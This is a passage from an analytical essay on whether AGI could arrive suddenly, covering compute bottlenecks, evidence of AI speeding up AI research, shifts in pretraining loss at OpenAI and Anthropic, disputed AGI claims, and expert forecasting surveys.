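If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, compute sets a limit that adding researchers cannot overcome. Progress could then explode only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

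Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute look like good substitutes. But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

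Neither estimate is solid. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and for lack of better figures Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If that ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The estimates therefore leave open the most important question, which is whether a good researcher can learn enough from small experiments or eventually has to test an idea at full size.

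AI might ease this bottleneck by getting more information from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic case assumes that AI would be no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI became better at this, the number of useful experiments could grow without more chips.

A shortage of compute could also limit the use of new algorithms after researchers have found them. Some algorithms improve results only in large training runs, so a company without more chips might discover methods it could not benefit from. Many past advances have been of this kind, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would suit it. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for different methods.

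### AI already doing AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the work that its researchers give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

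The doubling does not come from a fixed test. The real gain was larger if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and smaller if they learned which tasks suit an agent, and either may have happened. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. This expense fits Tadepalli's suspicion that efficiency is the tighter constraint.

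Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

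METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial that gives cleaner evidence about what a better model adds. Participants worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random, and had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those using the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues had asked for an experiment of this sort. If the same gain applied to all of AI research, it would meet their 15 percent threshold only if the two models were less than about four points apart on the index. Making a script faster is also close to an ideal task for AI, since the result is a single number that a computer can measure.

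The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic, which let a METR team examine its research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

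These estimates could change a good deal. The pace is between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method, and only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

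People who expect a fast loop find the result alarming. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of a well-known scenario of runaway AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

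Still, doubling the pace shortens ten years of research to five, not to a few months. The acceleration also may not sustain itself. If a company doubled its pace by spending far more on AI agents, progress might stay at the new rate once that spending levelled off. The evidence is enough to make premise 2 doubtful when "long research" means several decades. For problems that would take people five or ten years, the premise would be false only if the feedback were much stronger than anyone has yet measured.

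### Scoring work that is better than any person's

Even a very fast research system needs a way to measure its progress, which is difficult when the goal is general work at or above the level of the best people. Suppose experts write the answers to a test and get 5 percent of them wrong. A perfect system would score 95 percent, while a system that matched every expert answer, mistakes included, would score 100 percent, so training on that test would reward the worse system.

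Poor judgement wastes most of the benefit of trying many ideas. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 research plans whose true quality follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the one that looks best. With perfect judgement, the chosen plan would on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan. If the judge's errors are as large as the real differences between plans, the gain falls to 1.8, and if they are three times as large, it falls to 0.8. A perfect judge would do slightly better than that with only three plans. Running more copies of an AI researcher produces more ideas, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

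AI is not yet good at the judging either. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

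Other measurements of research judgement are more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which an AI model's choices about what to do next in a research project beat the human researchers' choices 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Ease of checking also can't fully explain where AI struggles, because OpenAI's agents did worst at work on serving code, which programs can largely test automatically.

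Some excellent work is easy to recognise, even for someone who could not have produced it. A proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician could find, and timing a program shows whether it runs faster. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a task of this kind, so AI might find one in as little as a year. He also thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, and is improving quickly there too.

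Todd's argument is strong for many of the obstacles in premise 1. To test a method for continual learning, researchers can give a system unfamiliar work, measure whether it improves, and check that it has kept its old skills. The argument is weaker for abilities that can only be judged over time. If a company wants to know whether a system develops the judgement of an employee with five years' experience, it may have to wait five years or trust a simulation. The same is true of testing a business strategy or a school reform, where luck also affects the outcome.

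Developers can ask one AI system to criticise another, since people can often confirm a mistake that they would not have found themselves. This helps less if both systems learned from the same data and miss the same mistakes. The difficulty of evaluating AI's work is therefore unlikely to stop AI from removing particular design obstacles, but it could limit rapid AI-driven improvement to a narrow range of tasks, starting with those where success can be clearly scored.

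### A fast loop and the four meanings of "sudden"

A feedback loop speeds up progress without making it discontinuous, but fast enough progress looks like a discontinuity to anyone who sees only occasional results. At twice the old pace, two models released six months apart differ by a year of earlier progress, so the newer one is only half a year ahead of the trend. Research would have to run at 21 times the old pace for the newer model to be ten years ahead, which AI Impacts counts as a substantial jump.

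A fast takeoff depends mainly on how strong the feedback is after AI reaches the human level. A feedback loop well above the threshold could take AI far beyond that level within a year or two. The takeoff in minutes or days that Bostrom describes is much harder to reach as long as each round of improvement requires a new training run. The run worked out earlier for 25,000 chips takes 116 days, which leaves time for only three rounds a year. Developers could shorten the rounds by using efficiency gains to train faster instead of training better models, and some improvements need no new run.

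Whether one developer gains a decisive lead depends more directly on whether the total exceeds 1. If two companies have equal staff and chips but one has algorithms twice as efficient, a total of 0.8 means that the leader's algorithms improve 13 percent more slowly than its rival's, and the rival catches up. At 1.12 they improve 9 percent faster, and at 2 twice as fast, so the lead keeps growing in both cases. In practice, rivals hire each other's staff and copy each other's ideas. Anthropic said its redactions were a way to avoid helping other AI developers, so it evidently thinks its methods would be useful to them.

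Even a fairly weak feedback loop would probably surprise the public. The acceleration at Anthropic is easier to see when the data include its unreleased models. If faster research first improves training code and mathematics, most people will have little reason to notice until a general improvement reaches the products they use.

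## How smooth measured AI progress has been

If partial solutions bring visible partial progress, as premise 3 holds, measures of AI progress should have risen fairly steadily while researchers worked on unsolved problems. Most measures have. The main exception is a sharp break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026, and how much it matters depends on what each measure counts.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

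Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 98 percent per step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. To someone who looks only at finished tasks, this 18-point gain in accuracy per step would make a nearly useless system seem fairly dependable.

Both descriptions are accurate. The jump is large for an employer who pays for finished tasks, but a forecaster can predict it by counting steps.

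Measures can also hide jumps. A test score can't exceed 100 percent, so even a far better system can gain only three points over one that scores 97. An average over many abilities can hide the fact that AI has gained the one employers were waiting for. Logarithmic scales make steady doubling look like a straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, usually appears on such a scale, where a rise from one hour to two looks the same as a rise from 100 hours to 200.

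The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

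### Emergent abilities

Researchers had earlier disputed whether AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, which meant it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose steeply above that level. If many abilities appeared this way, AGI might too.

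Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models, known as emergent abilities, came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One of them, exact match, gives no credit for a sum with a single wrong digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain emergent abilities by scoring them more harshly.

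A different scoring rule doesn't remove every threshold. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. In some fields, all-or-nothing scoring is also the right choice. One false step invalidates a proof, so a mathematician gets little from a system that gets about 95 percent of the steps right. Many jumps are predictable if researchers measure the right thing, but users may still find them sudden.

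### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids all-or-nothing scoring by giving partial credit for every prediction. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is based on the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right piece a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69.

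Companies usually keep their models' loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's series, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

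Most of the fall in pretraining loss came at the end of the period. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between 4 and 10.

The break is large, but AI Impacts would not count it as a substantial jump. At 0.156 a year, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. The same drop would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so after subtracting the nine months that passed, OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its trend in November. AI Impacts requires ten years of progress in a single step, but OpenAI spread this gain over several models.

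The result also depends on the choice of trend. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in at most about a year. If it had kept falling by 0.08 a year, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026, well below the actual figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on GPT-4 by this measure almost three years later. Two early models are too few to establish a trend, but the whole series looks more like a long pause followed by partial catching up than like steady progress followed by an explosion.

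Some of the pause may be a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces after GPT-4. If the new method produced 10 percent fewer, longer pieces, each would be harder to predict, and loss per piece would rise by 11 percent even if the model was no worse. This could hide real progress around 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

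A smooth loss curve is also a poor guide to when particular abilities will appear. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the 2026 rate, or in about a year and a half at the earlier rate. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

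### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing its own losses. 机器之心 lists them and describes the curve as clearly steeper in 2026:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

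Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster since April, but the acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, about halfway between Mythos Preview and the November model.

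METR reached a similar view, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies use different test data, so Anthropic's lower loss (0.237, compared with OpenAI's 0.761) does not mean that its model predicts better.

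### Why ability did not jump with the loss

Measures of what finished models can do show no break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR looked for one in the Epoch Capabilities Index and in its own METR Capability Index and found none. The following comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports it:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
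| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the index rose by 22 points, or about 24 a year, while loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in nineteen months, or about 17 a year, while loss fell steeply. OpenAI's models therefore did not improve faster on this index when their loss fell faster. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. As Kaplan points out, loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

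On 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a note, which Techkoll summarises and METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models differ in how well they use longer answers, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the underlying model predicts text no better. At OpenAI, the balance between progress in this skill and progress in text prediction has changed over time. Both ability indexes let models write as much as they need, so their scores reflect both kinds of progress.

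Steady overall progress could hide a break in one of its sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gain 18 points in one year, 2 from better pretraining and 16 from better use of long answers. The next year they gain 13 points from pretraining and 5 from long answers. Pretraining's contribution has risen more than sixfold, but the total gain is still 18 points.

If the hypothesis is right, it supports premise 3 in one respect. Ability has risen smoothly partly because it has several sources, and a burst in one can make up for a slowdown in another. But the bursts could coincide. If pretraining and reinforcement learning both sped up in the same year, ability would rise much faster than either past trend suggests.

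### Competing explanations for the accelerations

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, criticises METR for leaving out a simple explanation of OpenAI's break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to make its pretraining runs larger during the previous two years. It could then apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another, larger run.

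Delays in applying research can produce a sharp break in measured progress even if researchers make progress steadily. A method that makes training 10 percent more efficient lowers the loss of a company's best model only when the company trains a new model with it. Twenty such methods, used together for the first time, make training about 6.7 times as efficient (1.1²⁰). A stock of unused chips would add to this effect.

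This explanation fits OpenAI's long pause well, but it counts against premise 3 because the partial solutions brought no visible progress until the company used them together. The problem for the premise is limited, since these solutions had accumulated for only about two years and finished models kept improving by other means.

Governments or companies could create a similar backlog on purpose. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to train models below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that researchers would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. A company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could then catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen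 and colleagues would therefore also restrict work on pretraining algorithms.

Another explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, because training compute had not grown any faster. He adds that some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier for other reasons, and that METR thinks such factors probably contributed in late 2025.

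AI help is a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's break. In March 2026 the company's agents still failed at most research tasks that would take a person a few hours, and the research behind Spud was done even earlier. AI help is a better explanation for what happened later that year, when the agents' success rate had doubled.

A third possibility is that companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had added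 a further speed-up to the one from reinforcement learning, we might expect some company to be moving at about four times its original pace, but each has sped up only once.

This is a good argument against treating Anthropic's acceleration as something new, but it relies on sparse public data. METR also saw internal evidence about what Anthropic's researchers were doing. The two explanations can both be partly right.

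Model size could matter too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that it fits a jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR had rejected a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a steeper slope. Epoch AI found the same pattern across the industry for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

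The explanations predict different things for 2027. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress should continue at the new pace without speeding up again. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the assistants improve. By December 2026, the steep part of OpenAI's series had lasted only about nine months, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

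The ability indexes contain no leap comparable to those AI Impacts found in other technologies. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph, so the difference equals about three months of progress.

Progress may not be as smooth in all kinds of work. Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. A fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Progress in other fields could be slower, or could come in jumps that nobody is measuring.

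### The AGI claims of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. He had already said AGI was here twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that standard in September. Brockman had called the model's release the beginning of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both men may be right, but their companies profit from the belief that AGI has arrived, which is a reason to look at the tests.

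AGI Society noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a test, then compared GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation; the coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines do paid human jobs. The only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on several other proposed dimensions.

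The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, but 72.6 percent on a test of computer use and 41.4 percent on a test of automating work. AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra only translated it into a form that a computer could check.

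If AGI has to do most economically valuable cognitive work, Brockman's claim was premature, because GPT-6 Astra matched the professional on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. On the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had long recommended, but he doubted that success on such games would carry over to open-ended real-world work.

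### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus and Brundage drew up their ten tasks in late 2024 for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. The evidence by December 2026 is much stronger for some than for others:

| Evidence so far | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Learn a new video game within hours; turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check |
| Partial | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description; make Nobel-standard discoveries |
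| Depends on careful testing | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer subtle questions about a new novel; write biographies without inventing facts; write legal briefs without inventing cases |
| Weak | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays |

AI's translation of the Bun program counts only partly towards the coding task, because the agents started from a working program rather than a description. The theorems of 2026 are the best candidates for Nobel-standard discoveries, but Marcus and Brundage asked for discoveries that change how a field thinks. Experts may take years to agree on whether the theorems have done that.

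The pass mark of eight allows only two failures, so an AI that can't write prizewinning books or screenplays has to succeed at everything else, including the discoveries. This makes the test stricter than most definitions of AGI, and a system could fail it while doing most office work better than the people who now do it. Very few adults could write an Oscar-standard screenplay, though Roytburg presents the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do.

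### Crossing a disputed threshold

People have argued for years over whether AGI has arrived, which suggests that no single model has met all the common definitions at once. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived in 2023, Brockman thought so in 2026, and Marcus still disagreed. By contrast, it was clear right away that the first nuclear test had worked. A jump in AI capability would end the argument only if it met even the strictest definition.

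But a dispute does not show that progress is slow. The time AI takes to get from the weakest definition to the strictest is the distance between them divided by the speed of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 60 points apart on Anthropic's index. At 29 points a year, AI would cover that distance in about two years. At ten times that speed, it would take two and a half months, and people might still be arguing about the weakest definition when a system met the strictest one.

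Some disagreement also comes from missing evidence. If nobody has tested a model on a year of unsupervised office work, people can argue for months about whether it could do the job, even if its ability rose overnight. AGI could therefore have sudden effects even if people don't agree on when it arrived.

Basil Halperin, an economist whom Roytburg interviewed, would look for AGI in real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), which doesn't require defining AGI. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. Rates would rise as soon as investors expected such growth, so a gradual rise would mean they saw it coming, while a sudden jump would mean they were surprised. Rates in September were far below the 10 percent that the boldest growth forecasts imply. This shows that investors did not expect explosive growth, though they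 may have been wrong.

### Etzioni's warning signs

In *How to Know if Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni asked whether we could wake up one morning to find that a superpowerful AI had emerged. Etzioni, who then ran the research institute that Paul Allen had founded, thought we would have warning. He proposed several canaries in the coal mine, achievements that should come well before human-level AI.

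One was AI that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni pointed out that people did almost all the work in machine learning, including choosing the question, collecting the data and deciding what counted as success. By late 2026, AI agents were running experiments and often chose the next step in a project better than researchers did, but people still set the priorities.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and one operator, Waymo, publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. But no company offers a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

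Etzioni's third example of a warning sign was an AI doctor, which would have to interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues as well as read scans. Language models can do much of the talking and reasoning, but human doctors remain responsible for treatment almost everywhere. Law and liability are part of the reason, so this warning sign could appear long after AI had the necessary skill.

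The signs on Etzioni's list have appeared gradually, as he expected, and anyone who followed them would have had years of notice that AI was advancing. The list was much less useful for judging how close human-level AI was. AI still couldn't drive on every road when it proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and research mathematics was not on the list. A warning sign has to come before the event it warns of, but the order in which AI has gained its abilities has surprised almost everyone who tried to predict it.

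## How experts judge the obstacles and the timing

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys agree with premise 1, that scaling up current methods won't be enough to reach AGI. Their agreement gives only limited support to the whole argument, because few surveys ask whether AGI will arrive suddenly. Most ask when it will arrive, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

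The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 percent thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. About two thirds of the participants came from academia and just over half from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

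Fewer than 475 people may have answered that question, because respondents could choose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) gives the share for one topic, robots and other AI with a body, which 31 percent (about 147 people) chose. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety mostly fit a group of 160 (58.75 percent, for example, is 94 out of 160). If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would represent about 110 to 120 people.

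"Current approaches" is also vague. One researcher might count a language model with continual learning as a larger version of current AI, while another might call it a new approach. Someone could therefore be among the 76 percent and still expect AGI within three years, after one more invention. Byrnes, who expects a very sudden arrival, would also be among them. The result supports premise 1 but is weak evidence about premises 2 and 3.

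The report is more optimistic than its most quoted figure suggests. Its chapter on AI with a body finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that perform at or above human level, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, explains in IBM's *Beyond big models* why she doubts that scaling alone is enough. She thinks current models lack a conceptual model of reality, so they often struggle with unfamiliar problems, and that researchers need to combine different approaches. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games somewhat weakens her point about unfamiliar problems.

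### A survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The full results appeared in 2025. The researchers defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

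The 1,714 people who answered this question together gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 percent date in a smaller survey was 2060. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so these are not the dates of a typical respondent. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10 percent, the average would be 50 percent, although nobody would hold that view.

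Another 774 people answered a question about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50 percent date was 2116. The gap between the two groups' dates is strange, because a machine that does every task better should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. The second group may have given a later date because they first had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

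The researchers' forecast depended on how the question was asked, even when the milestone stayed the same. When respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, their 50 percent date was 2040, 17 years away. When others were asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year, the 50 percent date was 2057, 34 years away.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

The same survey asked three questions about the period after HLMI, which come closer to suddenness:

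| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | About even (41–60%) |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI? | 20% |
| Will it be dramatically faster 30 years after? | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at all professions 2 years after HLMI? | 10% |
| Will it be vastly better 30 years after? | 60% |

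The survey's explosion argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents found this more plausible than a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI. The longer period explains part of the difference, and the argument claims only that the feedback loop could have this effect. Its five years also start later, when AI is actually doing the research, because companies might take years to adopt HLMI after it becomes able to do that work.

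The answers are nearly the same as in 2016, when only the last figure was different, at 50 percent. Over the same period, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047. Forecasts about timing are a poor substitute for forecasts about takeoff, because researchers revised the first without much change to the second.

On these figures, the median researcher thinks a takeoff within two years is possible but unlikely. The survey had no question about a discontinuity on the way to HLMI, the kind of suddenness that the argument from obstacles is best suited to rule out.

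METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey that asked about acceleration directly. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) considered several hypothetical test results. For each one, they predicted how much AI progress would speed up and how society would change. This design can separate disagreements about what AI will be able to do from disagreements about the consequences, but eighteen people are enough only for a pilot.

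### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

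The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without the assumption behind it. Combining the median answers gives a rough unconditional forecast of 40 percent by 2050 (80 percent of 50 percent), rising to 50 percent only around 2057. The forecast also includes the time the panel would need to recognise AGI, which could be long, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed.

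Questions about what a panel will later decide are easy to misread. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post launching the panel, found such an error in the first report, and the institute corrected it. For example, a forecaster may be sure that AI progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. Asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", she would answer 20 percent, although she gives rapid progress almost no chance. The 2026 question about AGI reduces this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

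Together, the surveys show how much the milestone and the wording matter:

| Milestone | Who and when | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
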